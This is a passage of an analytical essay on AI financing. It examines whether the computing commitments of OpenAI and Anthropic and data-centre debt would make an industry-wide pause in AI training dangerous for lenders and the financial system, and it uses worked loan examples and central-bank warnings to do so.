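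OpenAI is in a weaker position. Investors committed $122 billion to it in March 2026, but it spends far more than it earns. In 2025 its revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and its spending reached $34 billion, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Revenue should reach roughly $36 billion in 2026, but The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company would use up $45 billion of cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for a single quarter at $13.5 billion.

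The March money would cover both years if all of it arrives and the forecasts hold. After that, OpenAI needs new investors. In July it expected to use up $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, and it has since cut its current fundraising target to $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

So the objection holds for ordinary borrowing, at least at Anthropic. OpenAI publishes no accounts, and outsiders know much less about what it owes. But Anthropic is also taking on something closer to real debt. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an agreement with Broadcom lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes (IOUs) instead of cash. Interest runs at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic breaches certain terms, and Broadcom adds it to the amount owed each quarter.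 At 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years. If Anthropic failed to pay, the loss would fall on Broadcom, a supplier, and not directly on a bank.

### How much computing they have promised to buy

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, now total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The rest runs to 2045. Radar Digital puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030, so OpenAI has committed less in total but must pay it much sooner.

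Older totals vary widely, mostly because they count different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), both written for Fortune on the day of Anthropic's first filing, give different totals from the same document. The OpenAI figures in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) are spending plans, which a company can change. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), from a small site that tracks the contracts, adds up signed deals.

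| Lab and date (2026) | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 26 October | $542–567 billion | Forlini's count of future computing and infrastructure |
| Anthropic, 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Kahn's count, which adds chip leases to cloud contracts |
| Anthropic, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind, in the amended filing |
| Anthropic, 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |
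| OpenAI, February | About $600 billion | Target for computing through 2030 |
| OpenAI, July | About $856 billion | Forecast for computing and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| OpenAI, November | $730.4 billion | Signed contracts, including optional upper limits |
| OpenAI, December | $750 billion | Commitments through 2030 |

### Can the labs get out of these contracts?

Anthropic can't easily get out of its biggest computing contracts. Even if it doesn't use the computing, it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so a delay in building a data centre also delays the payments. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach,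 and can drop any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver.

A pause would be neither of those things. Anthropic might argue that a government ban on training excused it from paying, but the suppliers could reply that their chips can still run models that have already been trained.

Contracts for about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total came with termination rights or depended on conditions, such as the supplier finding the money to build. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion under these contracts by September 2027, so dropping them would save very little in the first year of a pause.

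Anthropic's deal to rent computing from SpaceX would help sooner. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by sometime in 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once everything is running. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Public information is not enough to answer the question for OpenAI. Its two largest contracts, about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, make up three-quarters of AIStockWire's total, and most of the cancellation terms are undisclosed.

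### Are the commitments really like debt?

These purchase commitments are like debt in the way that matters most here, because they fix payments years ahead while income can fall. Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, by Kahn's account, it had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered, a tiny fraction of what it has agreed to buy.

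Lenders also count on the commitments for repayment. According to Forkast, special-purpose vehicles have taken on $71 billion of debt to buy chips for Anthropic.

Defaulting on a supply contract is usually less damaging than defaulting on a loan of the same size, though. A lender has already handed over its money, whereas a supplier that loses a customer three years into a ten-year contract still has the chips and the building, doesn't have to provide the other seven years of electricity and service, and can look for another customer. SpaceX told the US market regulator in June that it could "easily" move Anthropic's capacity to others because computing was so scarce. That is believable if one lab leaves, but much less so if every lab stops training in the same month.

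Contracts between two companies are also easier to renegotiate than bonds with thousands of owners. SpaceX and Anthropic rewrote theirs between June and October, though they made it larger. Several suppliers also own part of the lab, which gives them another reason to be patient. The funding round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May included $15 billion from hyperscalers, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the companies that sell Anthropic its computing are also among its shareholders and lenders. If they forced it into bankruptcy, they would lose the value of their shares as well as a customer. But the overlap also means that a bad pause would hurt them as suppliers, shareholders and lenders at the same time.

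### A lab with no debt runs out of money

A lab that has never borrowed can still leave a lender without full repayment, as an example with invented numbers shows. The lab earns $40 billion a year, owes $60 billion a year for computing, and spends $10 billion on staff and everything else. It has $30 billion in the bank. The lab buys half of its computing from a cash-rich hyperscaler to run finished models for customers. It buys the other half from a neocloud, which borrowed heavily to build a data centre for the lab's training runs.

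Then a pause begins, and investors refuse to put in any more money. The lab is spending $70 billion a year and taking in $40 billion, so it loses $2.5 billion a month and its cash lasts a year. From then on it has only $30 billion a year for computing bills of $60 billion.

The lab will pay the hyperscaler first, because without the hyperscaler's chips it would have no product to sell. The neocloud gets nothing. It can sue, and a bankruptcy court might split the money differently, but the neocloud's own loan payments are due in the meantime. The lab's shareholders have lost most of their money by this point, and the neocloud's lenders may lose some of theirs, even though they never lent money to the lab.

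Now suppose that the lab can cancel the neocloud's contract on 90 days' notice. It gives notice on the first day, loses $7.5 billion over three months, and then breaks even with $22.5 billion in the bank. The lab survives, but the neocloud loses its customer nine months earlier than under the strict contract. An exit clause makes the lab safer by moving the risk to the supplier, so it does not make the financial system as a whole safer.

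OpenAI looks more like the lab in the example than Anthropic does. Its revenue is close to $40 billion and it depends on new capital, although its cash would probably last longer than a year.

Anthropic could keep paying its bills for quite a while. This assumes that its revenue stays at the third-quarter rate, about $68 billion a year, and that it raises no more money and cancels no commitments. Its costs besides computing are roughly $23 billion a year, excluding donation charges. Commitments of $70.7 billion come due in the first year, which would leave it about $26 billion short. From then until the end of 2030, commitments average about $117 billion a year, and the annual shortfall would grow to about $72 billion. Cash of $210 billion would last about three and a half years, or a little under two and a half if revenue halved at the start.

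These are rough estimates. Some of the commitments may not be cash payments (such as the Broadcom notes), and Anthropic would surely try to renegotiate well before the money ran out. But Amodei hoped that his proposed slowdown would gain an extra year or two, and Anthropic could apparently afford that even with no growth.

One reason is that finished models are profitable to run. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. Zinner puts total computing costs at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion, so most of the computing was for other purposes, chiefly research and training. A pause would remove much of the need for that computing, but Anthropic would have to keep paying for it until its contracts allowed it to cut back.

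Amodei has said that he plans for this sort of disappointment. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic orders computing years before it knows what its revenue will be, and sizes its orders around a forecast near the 10th percentile, which he expects growth to fall below only about one time in ten. An industry-wide pause could easily push growth below that forecast, because demand forecasts don't usually account for a ban on the next product.

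### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that to meet its commitments "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". This is the closest a lab has come to supporting the argument's third premise, that borrowers can pay only if growth continues. But Anthropic was writing about revenue, and did not quite claim that it must keep training more capable models.

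Other parts of the filing come closer to that. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is for AI to improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators in, as Amodei promised in September, but wants any limits on how fast AI is developed to apply to the whole industry. On this reading, competition stops Anthropic from pausing by itself. Its contracts with suppliers make losing more expensive, but with around $200 billion in hand it is in no danger of missing a payment soon.

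Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its safety assessments may lead it to postpone a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). These are much smaller steps than a pause, since a company can hold back one model while training the next. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that before each launch, boards ask their finance chiefs to work out what a 90-day delay would cost. On the rough figures above, 90 days without growth would use up about $6.5 billion of Anthropic's cash, which it could manage. It might be harder to explain a missed revenue target to people who had just bought the shares.

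Those people would have little power to overrule the decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of others and the company's stated purpose. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which buyers had the chance to read before they bought $81 billion of shares.

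### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind doesn't need to raise money from investors because its owner, Alphabet, can pay for it out of advertising and cloud computing revenue. If DeepMind stopped training new models, Alphabet could use the chips to run existing ones or rent them to customers. Meta's AI lab is in much the same position. Both labs could survive a pause more easily than OpenAI could, and somewhat more easily than Anthropic could.

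Their parent companies are still exposed to the independent labs. Alphabet is counting on at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic, owns some of its shares, and has agreed to help finance its chips. According to Rijo, Alphabet can also make up to $30 billion of funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets. If a pause hurt Anthropic's sales, it might not receive some of that money when it needed it.

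SpaceX trains its own frontier models and also rents computing to a rival. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Even if its own lab withstood a pause, SpaceX could still lose about a third of its revenue.

The labs' own borrowing matters less than whether their suppliers can cope with losing them as customers. Microsoft could lose OpenAI's payments and still have one of the most profitable businesses in the world. Oracle has much less to fall back on, since OpenAI accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion in AI computing contracts that AIStockWire lists for it.

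## How would a pause affect the repayment of data-centre debt?

A pause would stop training runs, but data-centre owners repay their loans from rent, so several things must happen before a lender loses money. The labs must need less computing, and they or the cloud companies that rent the buildings must then stop paying or negotiate a lower price. The data centre's income must fall far enough to breach the terms of its loan, or the loan must come due when no lender will refinance it. Even then, lenders lose money only if the site and any guarantees are worth less than the debt.

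How far this chain runs depends a lot on what exactly the labs stop doing.

### What the labs use their computing for

OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research (including training), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devoted a larger share of its computing to research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of that, or about 27%. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) also puts the share for serving customers at less than a third.

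The big training runs that produce a finished model account for a small share of AI labs' spending on research computing. Epoch AI found that they took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024, and that most of the money went on experiments. At two much smaller Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of spending, not of calculations, and OpenAI's figure is two years old, so its share could be quite different now.

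The frontier labs also use less than half of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Its middle estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceX's lab add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a main estimate of about 16 million running worldwide, so the five labs used about 38%. Smaller developers, freely available models and the systems that pick adverts and videos probably account for much of the rest.

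### Four kinds of pause

A limit on the pace of capability gains, which is roughly what Amodei proposed in September, would leave most of this computing in use. The labs would still train models, but with smaller or less frequent improvements, and might spend more of their computing on safety tests.

Halting the largest training runs would free only about 5% of a lab's computing, assuming half goes to research and a tenth of that half goes to final training runs. For the five labs together, that is about 2% of the world's AI computing. The indirect effect could be larger, because a lab has less reason to run experiments if it can't use the results in a big model.

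Halting all frontier research computing would free half of OpenAI's capacity and as much as 73% of Anthropic's. If the other labs fall in the same range, between 19% and 28% of the world's AI computing would need a new use. That share is probably higher now, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the rest of the industry.

The harshest version of a pause would also restrict the use of existing models, which goes beyond what most people mean by the word. Hepp mentions in his Chicago Booth article that US lawmakers proposed in July 2026 to let the government shut down the most powerful models. Such an order could eliminate both the labs' income and their need for chips.

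| Kind of pause | Labs' computing it would free | Labs' present income | Main danger to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the pace of gains | Little or none | Continues | Fewer tenants for new sites |
| Halt to the largest runs | Roughly 5%, more if experiments stop too | Continues | Much the same |
| Halt to all frontier research | Half to three-quarters | Continues, though prices may fall | Tenants ask for lower rents or leave when they can |
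| Research halt plus limits on use | Up to all of it | Falls, perhaps sharply | Tenants default |

All four would lower forecasts of how much computing the labs will want in 2030. Developers who have started building without a tenant would be affected almost at once, but a developer with a signed 15-year lease might not be affected for years.

### Could inference fill the freed capacity?

Customers have been asking for more computing than the industry can supply. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that companies were not buying enough to meet full demand, despite record spending. In May, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the price of using an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% so far that year. It also found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and generate, seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

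Suppose a research halt freed a quarter of the world's AI computing. Other uses of AI chips would have to grow by a third to absorb it. Computing capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that rate growth of a third takes less than four months. Freeing the capacity would be like opening four months' worth of new data centres on the same day, which is a lot of computing to sell at once but not an impossible amount.

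The labs also have plenty of room to cut prices. According to R&D World, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference (the share of the price left after paying to run the model) rose from 38% to more than 70%, and later to above 85% for one model. Anthropic's accounts fit the higher figure, since serving customers cost it about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

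If Anthropic had used all of its first-half computing to serve customers, it would have had about 3.7 times as much to sell. It could then have cut its prices by 73% and earned the same revenue, provided that customers bought 3.7 times as much. If it had sold all of that computing at prices about 85% lower, its revenue would have only just covered its computing bill, leaving nothing for staff.

The capacity Anthropic has on order is a harder problem. If serving customers still costs about 15% of revenue, Anthropic was spending on it at an annual rate of about $10 billion in the third quarter. It owes $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the year to September 2027, so customers would have to use about seven times as much to fill all the capacity it must pay for. They might do so at a low enough price, but lower prices would also reduce what Anthropic earns from its existing customers.

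Demand would also be unlikely to keep growing so fast. Much of the growth in 2026 came from coding and from agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and better models made both possible. During a pause, growth would have to come from more people adopting existing models. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than computing capacity, so sellers may have to find even more customers than one would expect from the number of chips.

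Anthropic should be able to move the work to different chips fairly easily. Forlini describes software that the company spent years building to spread its work across several makes of chip and several clouds. Location may be more of a problem. Training can happen far from users, so developers have built some of the biggest sites where power was cheap. But many inference services need to be near cities to answer quickly. Manzi, Georges and colleagues, writing for the rating agency's parent company S&P Global, warn that large, purpose-built data centres in remote places could be hard to rent out again. Distance matters less for an agent that works for an hour, since its user won't notice a delay of a fraction of a second.

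Therefore, inference could probably fill most of the capacity that a research halt would free today, though at noticeably lower prices. It is much less certain to fill all the capacity the labs have ordered for 2027 and later.

If only one lab stopped, its rivals might take over its capacity within weeks. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre xAI had built for itself with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. xAI hadn't paused, but the deal shows how much a lab may pay for a competitor's chips. If all the labs stopped together, each would have spare capacity and none would need more for training, so the chips would have to go to inference or to other cloud customers at whatever price they would pay. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic won't slow down alone, the labs are more likely to accept a joint pause,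 which would be harder on the companies that lease data centres to them.

### Why tenants might keep paying

Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab owes the same amount even if its chips sit idle. A pause would therefore hurt the lab first. The supplier would lose income only if the lab ran out of money, got out of the contract or persuaded the supplier to accept less.

A contract's exit terms matter more to lenders than its size. Hepp points out that a 10-year agreement protects lenders very little if the customer can cancel it after 90 days. SpaceX's first deal with Anthropic, which the two companies later enlarged, set a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). The full term was worth nearly $45 billion, but a lender could count on only three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

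Data-centre leases are usually stricter. Lenders to a data centre rely on its lease for repayment, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Hyperion deal. A common lease runs for 15 years, and lenders expect the rent over that time to repay the loan or reduce it to an agreed final sum. Rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant can refuse. They won't accept a tenant's right to leave without cause, and Clifford Chance advises that any right to leave early should come with a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt.

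Not every lease is written the way the briefing recommends. Carrier Management (2026) notes that investors in the biggest deals want a lease at least as long as the loan, but that data centres have traditionally had several tenants who come and go while the owner is still repaying. CoreWeave's loan also outlasts its customer contracts, and Hyperion's four-year leases are shorter than its debt, though Meta's guarantee partly makes up for this.

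In many cases the tenant is a hyperscaler, not a lab. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported large data-centre loans by themselves, so they in effect relied on the hyperscalers' good credit. If a tenant can keep paying rent after losing a lab's business, the loss therefore does not reach the lender.

The risk to repayment might return when a lease ends. Hyperscalers own many data centres and rent others, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects that if demand fell, they might move work from rented buildings into their own. Rented sites would then lose tenants even if total computing use had fallen only a little.

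Some tenants would try to get out of their leases sooner, perhaps by claiming that a government order to stop training was force majeure, an outside event that excuses a company from a contract. Landlords, like the labs' suppliers, could reply that existing models still need somewhere to run. A pause would also give new cause for the lawsuits that the law firm Quinn Emanuel already expects over take-or-pay contracts, guarantees that fail when lenders need them, and the value of chips pledged for loans.

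Other tenants would try to renegotiate their leases. With many landlords looking for tenants, a landlord might well accept a 20% rent cut in exchange for a longer lease rather than face an empty site and a lawsuit. Whether it could afford the cut would depend on the terms of its loan.

### A worked example: the $10 billion data centre

Suppose that the owners of a data centre spent $10 billion on the building and its power supply. They put in $2 billion of their own money and borrowed $8 billion at 7% interest, to be repaid in equal yearly amounts over 15 years. The yearly payment is

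$8 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁵) = about $0.88 billion.

After running costs, the owners have $1.15 billion a year left from the tenant's rent. That is 1.31 times the year's loan payment, a ratio lenders call the debt-service cover. All of these numbers are invented, though 80% debt is within the 70–80% range that Van Nieuwerburgh thinks likely for data-centre buildings and power systems.

| What happens to net rent | Net rent a year | Cover |
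|---|---|---|
| The tenant pays in full | $1.15 billion | 1.31 |
| Falls by 12% | $1.01 billion | 1.15 |
| Falls by 20% | $0.92 billion | 1.05 |
| Falls by about 24% | $0.88 billion | 1.00 |
| Falls by 30% | $0.81 billion | 0.92 |

The landlord could accept a 20% cut in rent and still pay the lenders in full. A fall of about 24% would leave no margin, and a fall of 30% would leave the landlord about $73 million short each year.

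A borrower can breach the terms of a loan even while paying on time, because lenders usually set other conditions, called covenants. If the covenant in this loan required cover of at least 1.15, a 12% fall in net rent would bring the owners to the limit. The lenders might then stop them from taking any profit and hold the spare cash in reserve, or demand that they repay part of the loan. The owners would lose income, but the lenders would have lost nothing and would be safer than without the covenant.

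A pause could cause a default before anyone had missed a payment if a loan's terms count the loss of a customer contract as a default. *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating*, from the investor newsletter abhcm (not a strong source), says that one CoreWeave loan treats serious trouble with an important customer contract as a possible default, and that lenders will first test that loan's cover in mid-2027.

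A cash reserve can last for years when the shortfall is small. If the site had saved six months of loan payments, about $0.44 billion, it could cover a shortfall of $73 million a year for six years. The owners could also put in more money to protect their $2 billion. A planned slowdown of a year or two might end before either source ran out.

The type of lease also affects cover. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays for tax, insurance and maintenance, so the owners keep nearly all of the rent. Suppose instead that the owners collected $1.45 billion in rent and spent $0.30 billion of it on those costs. They would start with the same $1.15 billion, but a 30% fall in rent would leave them with about $0.72 billion, because their costs wouldn't fall. Cover would drop to 0.81, compared with 0.92 under the triple-net lease.

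A tenant that had bought the chips and other equipment in a data centre would be slow to leave, at least while the chips could still earn money by running existing models. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $10 billion pays for buildings and power for roughly 770 megawatts of computing, and the equipment to fill them would cost about another $21 billion.

### How a strong tenant's guarantee changes the result

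Now suppose the site's tenant is a young AI cloud company and a hyperscaler has guaranteed its rent. During a pause, the tenant can't pay its full rent, and net rent falls by 30%. The hyperscaler pays the missing $345 million a year, so net rent returns to $1.15 billion and cover to 1.31. Neither the owners nor the lenders lose anything. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* describes guarantees of this kind, under which the guarantor pays the contracted rent if the tenant doesn't.

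ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* describes how TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, issued bonds to build a site that the cloud company Fluidstack agreed to rent. Google conditionally guaranteed Fluidstack's lease and received rights to buy shares in return.

Investors seem to think a hyperscaler's guarantee is nearly as good as having the hyperscaler as the tenant. Clifford Chance compares two similar projects by the same developer. A hyperscaler rents Beacon Point in Texas directly, while at River Bend in Louisiana a hyperscaler guarantees a tenant with no credit rating. Investors asked for only about 0.2 percentage points more interest on River Bend, which on an $8 billion loan would be about $16 million in the first year. The firm warns that the deals also differed in timing and in how they dealt with construction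 risk.

A weaker guarantee might not be enough. If the hyperscaler had promised at most $50 million a year, cover would rise only from 0.92 to 0.97, and income would still fall short of the debt payments. Some guarantees begin only when the tenant starts paying rent, so if a pause stopped the project during construction, the bondholders might have neither a guarantee nor a finished building. The guarantor must also remain able to pay, which is the doubt about Broadcom's promise to the lenders financing Anthropic's chips.

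The guarantee moves the loss to a company that can probably bear it. If 100 sites like this one, with $800 billion of debt between them, all lost 30% of their net rent at once, the guarantors would owe $34.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of the five big hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2025. If every site stood empty, they would owe $115 billion a year, or about 30% of that spending. This would be painful, but a pause would also give hyperscalers a reason to build less, and they could use the money they saved to pay the rent on sites they had already guaranteed.

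### When the loan comes due

The loan in the example never needs refinancing because the rent gradually repays it, but many data-centre loans do. A bank or private credit fund usually lends the money for construction, and the developer replaces that loan with long-term bonds once the building is finished and earning rent. Fortune (2025) reported that construction loans need refinancing after three to five years, when credit may be scarcer. A developer whose loan comes due during a pause could have trouble refinancing it even if its tenant pays the rent every month.

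Suppose instead that the rest of the same site's loan comes due after five years. The owners have made every payment and still owe $6.17 billion. Lenders are nervous about AI, so they now want 9% interest, along with the same cover of 1.31 and repayment over the next ten years. Even if net rent is still $1.15 billion, they will lend at most $5.64 billion, so the owners must find about $0.5 billion or persuade the existing lenders to wait. If net rent has also fallen by 30%, the new lenders will offer only about $3.95 billion, leaving a gap of $2.2 billion. That is more than the owners put in at the start, so they might hand the site to the lenders instead.

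Carrier Management notes that the owners could put in more money to reduce the amount they need to refinance, though this would lower their returns. Lenders also often have good reason to extend a loan, since the alternative is selling a data centre in a bad market.

The timing of repayments looks safer than it did a year ago. PREA Quarterly (2026), a property investors' journal, reports that the "maturity wall", a large group of loans due at around the same time, has receded because more developers have sold long-term bonds. Manzi and colleagues expect the end dates of leases to cluster about ten years from now, long after a two-year pause starting soon would have ended. But some debt needs refinancing sooner. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes lenders and hyperscalers preparing in 2026 for a round of renewals and refinancings. Borrowers with unfinished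 buildings or short loans are therefore most at risk, especially those with both.

### Loans against chips

Loans secured by chips carry an extra risk because chips go out of date quickly. Much of the equipment from the internet and wireless booms still runs today, but George Calhoun of the Stevens Institute of Technology warns that AI hardware may not last as well (quoted in Paoli, 2025, *Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat'*).

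Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of chips with the help of a $70 million loan, which it repays in five equal yearly instalments. The chips lose 30% of their value each year. After two years the company owes $42 million and the chips are worth $49 million, enough to cover the debt. If a pause then halved the price of used chips, they would be worth $24.5 million. The lender would lose $17.5 million, but only if the borrower also stopped paying.

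A pause affecting every lab makes it more likely that both things happen together. Hepp warns that if several large labs failed to honour their commitments, many used chips could reach the market at once and bring prices down. The pause may also offset this slightly, because labs that aren't training bigger models have less reason to replace working chips with the newest ones. Chip loans tend to be shorter than property loans, so the lender gets its money back sooner. In the example, a pause starting in the fifth year would leave only $14 million at risk.

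### How much the lenders would lose

Lenders can still recover money after a borrower defaults. Suppose that net rent at the $10 billion site, with its original 15-year loan and no guarantee or reserve, fell by 30% in the first year and stayed there. The owners would lose their $2 billion and the lenders would take over the site. The remaining net rent of $0.81 billion a year would repay a loan of about $7.3 billion over 15 years at 7% interest, so the lenders would lose about $0.7 billion, or 8% of what they lent. If they extended the repayment period by two and a half years and the rent kept coming, they would lose nothing.

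A vacancy would be much worse for lenders. If the same site stood empty for two years and was then let at half the original net rent, the remaining 13 years of rent would be worth about $4.2 billion at the start of the loan, so the lenders would lose nearly half their money. That estimate ignores the cost of maintaining the empty site and the building's value at the end of the 15 years.

After the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, Manzi and colleagues write, data-centre vacancy reached 50% to 70% in places such as Northern Virginia, Dallas and Silicon Valley, and property values collapsed. Developers had built well ahead of demand, whereas most of today's projects have a tenant before construction starts. If tenants were financially strong and had long leases, a pause that left existing models in use would probably produce more cases like the 8% loss than like the empty building. A ban on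 using the models could empty many buildings at once, and lenders could no longer count on finding another AI company to move in.

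## What have central banks and the IMF warned about?

Central banks have warned for more than a year that losses on AI could spread through the financial system. Supporters of the "too big to pause" argument could cite many of these warnings for its final premise, that the losses would be more than the system can absorb. But the officials are mostly worried about disappointing profits, not a decision to stop training new models. When the Bank of England estimated the effects of a crash in AI shares, it found that the British economy would be seriously harmed but that British banks could withstand the losses.

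### Why the Bank of England thinks trouble could spread

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In November 2026, it described AI financing as complex, circular and opaque to explain why a problem in one place might spread to another.

The financing is complex because many contracts can stand between investors and the company whose payments will repay them, as at Meta's Hyperion. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that coordinates the world's central banks, call such deals "shadow borrowing" because they are debt in all but name. They add, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tap Private Credit to Fuel AI Growth*, that the deals tie hyperscalers more closely to private credit funds, insurers and the banks that lend to the vehicles.

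Financing is circular when a supplier puts money into a customer that then buys its products. Four US senators gave an example in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Nvidia owns a stake in CoreWeave, which fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for computing and received $350 million in CoreWeave shares as part of the deal. If OpenAI cut back, CoreWeave would lose revenue, Nvidia would lose chip sales and part of the value of its stake, and OpenAI's CoreWeave shares would fall.

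The Bank of England warned in July that financial firms may not know how much they could lose on AI, because some of their exposure is indirect. Even if losses are limited, lenders that can't tell which borrowers are in trouble may stop lending to all of them.

The Bank of England is also worried about weaknesses that have little to do with AI. Conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices and interest rates, leaving some households and businesses with less money to spare. Governments owe more and would find it harder to pay for a rescue. Private credit funds and hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow heavily) also have problems. In November the Bank concluded that these pressures, together with the new links created by AI financing, "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously", meaning that several weak spots could give way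 at once.

### From AI shares to government bonds

Hedge funds can spread losses from AI shares to markets unrelated to AI. Suppose a fund has $10 billion from investors and borrows another $40 billion. It holds $20 billion of AI shares and $30 billion of government bonds.

AI shares then fall by 25%, which costs the fund $5 billion, or half its investors' money. It now holds $45 billion of assets with $5 billion of its own behind them, a ratio of nine to one instead of five to one. If its lenders insist on the old ratio, it has to cut its assets to $25 billion by selling $20 billion of them. Much of that could be government bonds, which are usually the easiest to sell quickly. If many funds did this together, bond prices would fall and interest rates would rise for governments, companies and people with mortgages.

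The Bank of England thinks this could happen in a severe shock, according to Morningstar. A mild version already happened in the autumn, when hedge funds reducing their borrowing amplified some market moves. Market participants told the Bank that such selling had helped push up interest rates on French government debt.

Even so, the Bank found that the effects on other markets had been limited and the UK financial system had been resilient. The market for gilts (UK government bonds) worked well and trading costs stayed within their normal range, even though AI shares did badly in November. Companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that month, though prices then partly recovered. This is fairly good evidence that a large fall in technology shares doesn't have to become a financial crisis, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the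 fall lasted for a year and borrowers began to default.

### The Bank's scenario: a 45% fall in US shares

In its July report the Bank described what might happen to Britain if investors decided that AI would be less productive and profitable than they had thought. Its staff assumed that US shares fell by 45% over six quarters, the dollar weakened for a long time, and credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe government debt, rose by 3.5 percentage points. A company that could have borrowed £100 million at 5% would then pay 8.5%, or another £3.5 million a year.

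The result was a 2.2 percentage point fall in UK GDP, probably enough to cause a recession if most of it came within a year or so. The rise in credit spreads caused about half of the fall (roughly 1.1 points), and the drop in share prices caused 36% (roughly 0.8 points). The credit part of the "too big to pause" argument therefore deserves attention, even though most headlines are about share prices.

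The Bank concluded that the damage to the economy was no worse than in two scenarios it had used to test British banks in 2024 and 2025, and the banks had come through both. It added that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly.

This result calls for caution because the scenario measures the effect on Britain, whose share indices contain few AI companies. The United States would probably suffer more, since AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. The scenario also assumes that the markets for US and UK government bonds keep working well. The Bank says the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure, as they would in the hedge fund example above.

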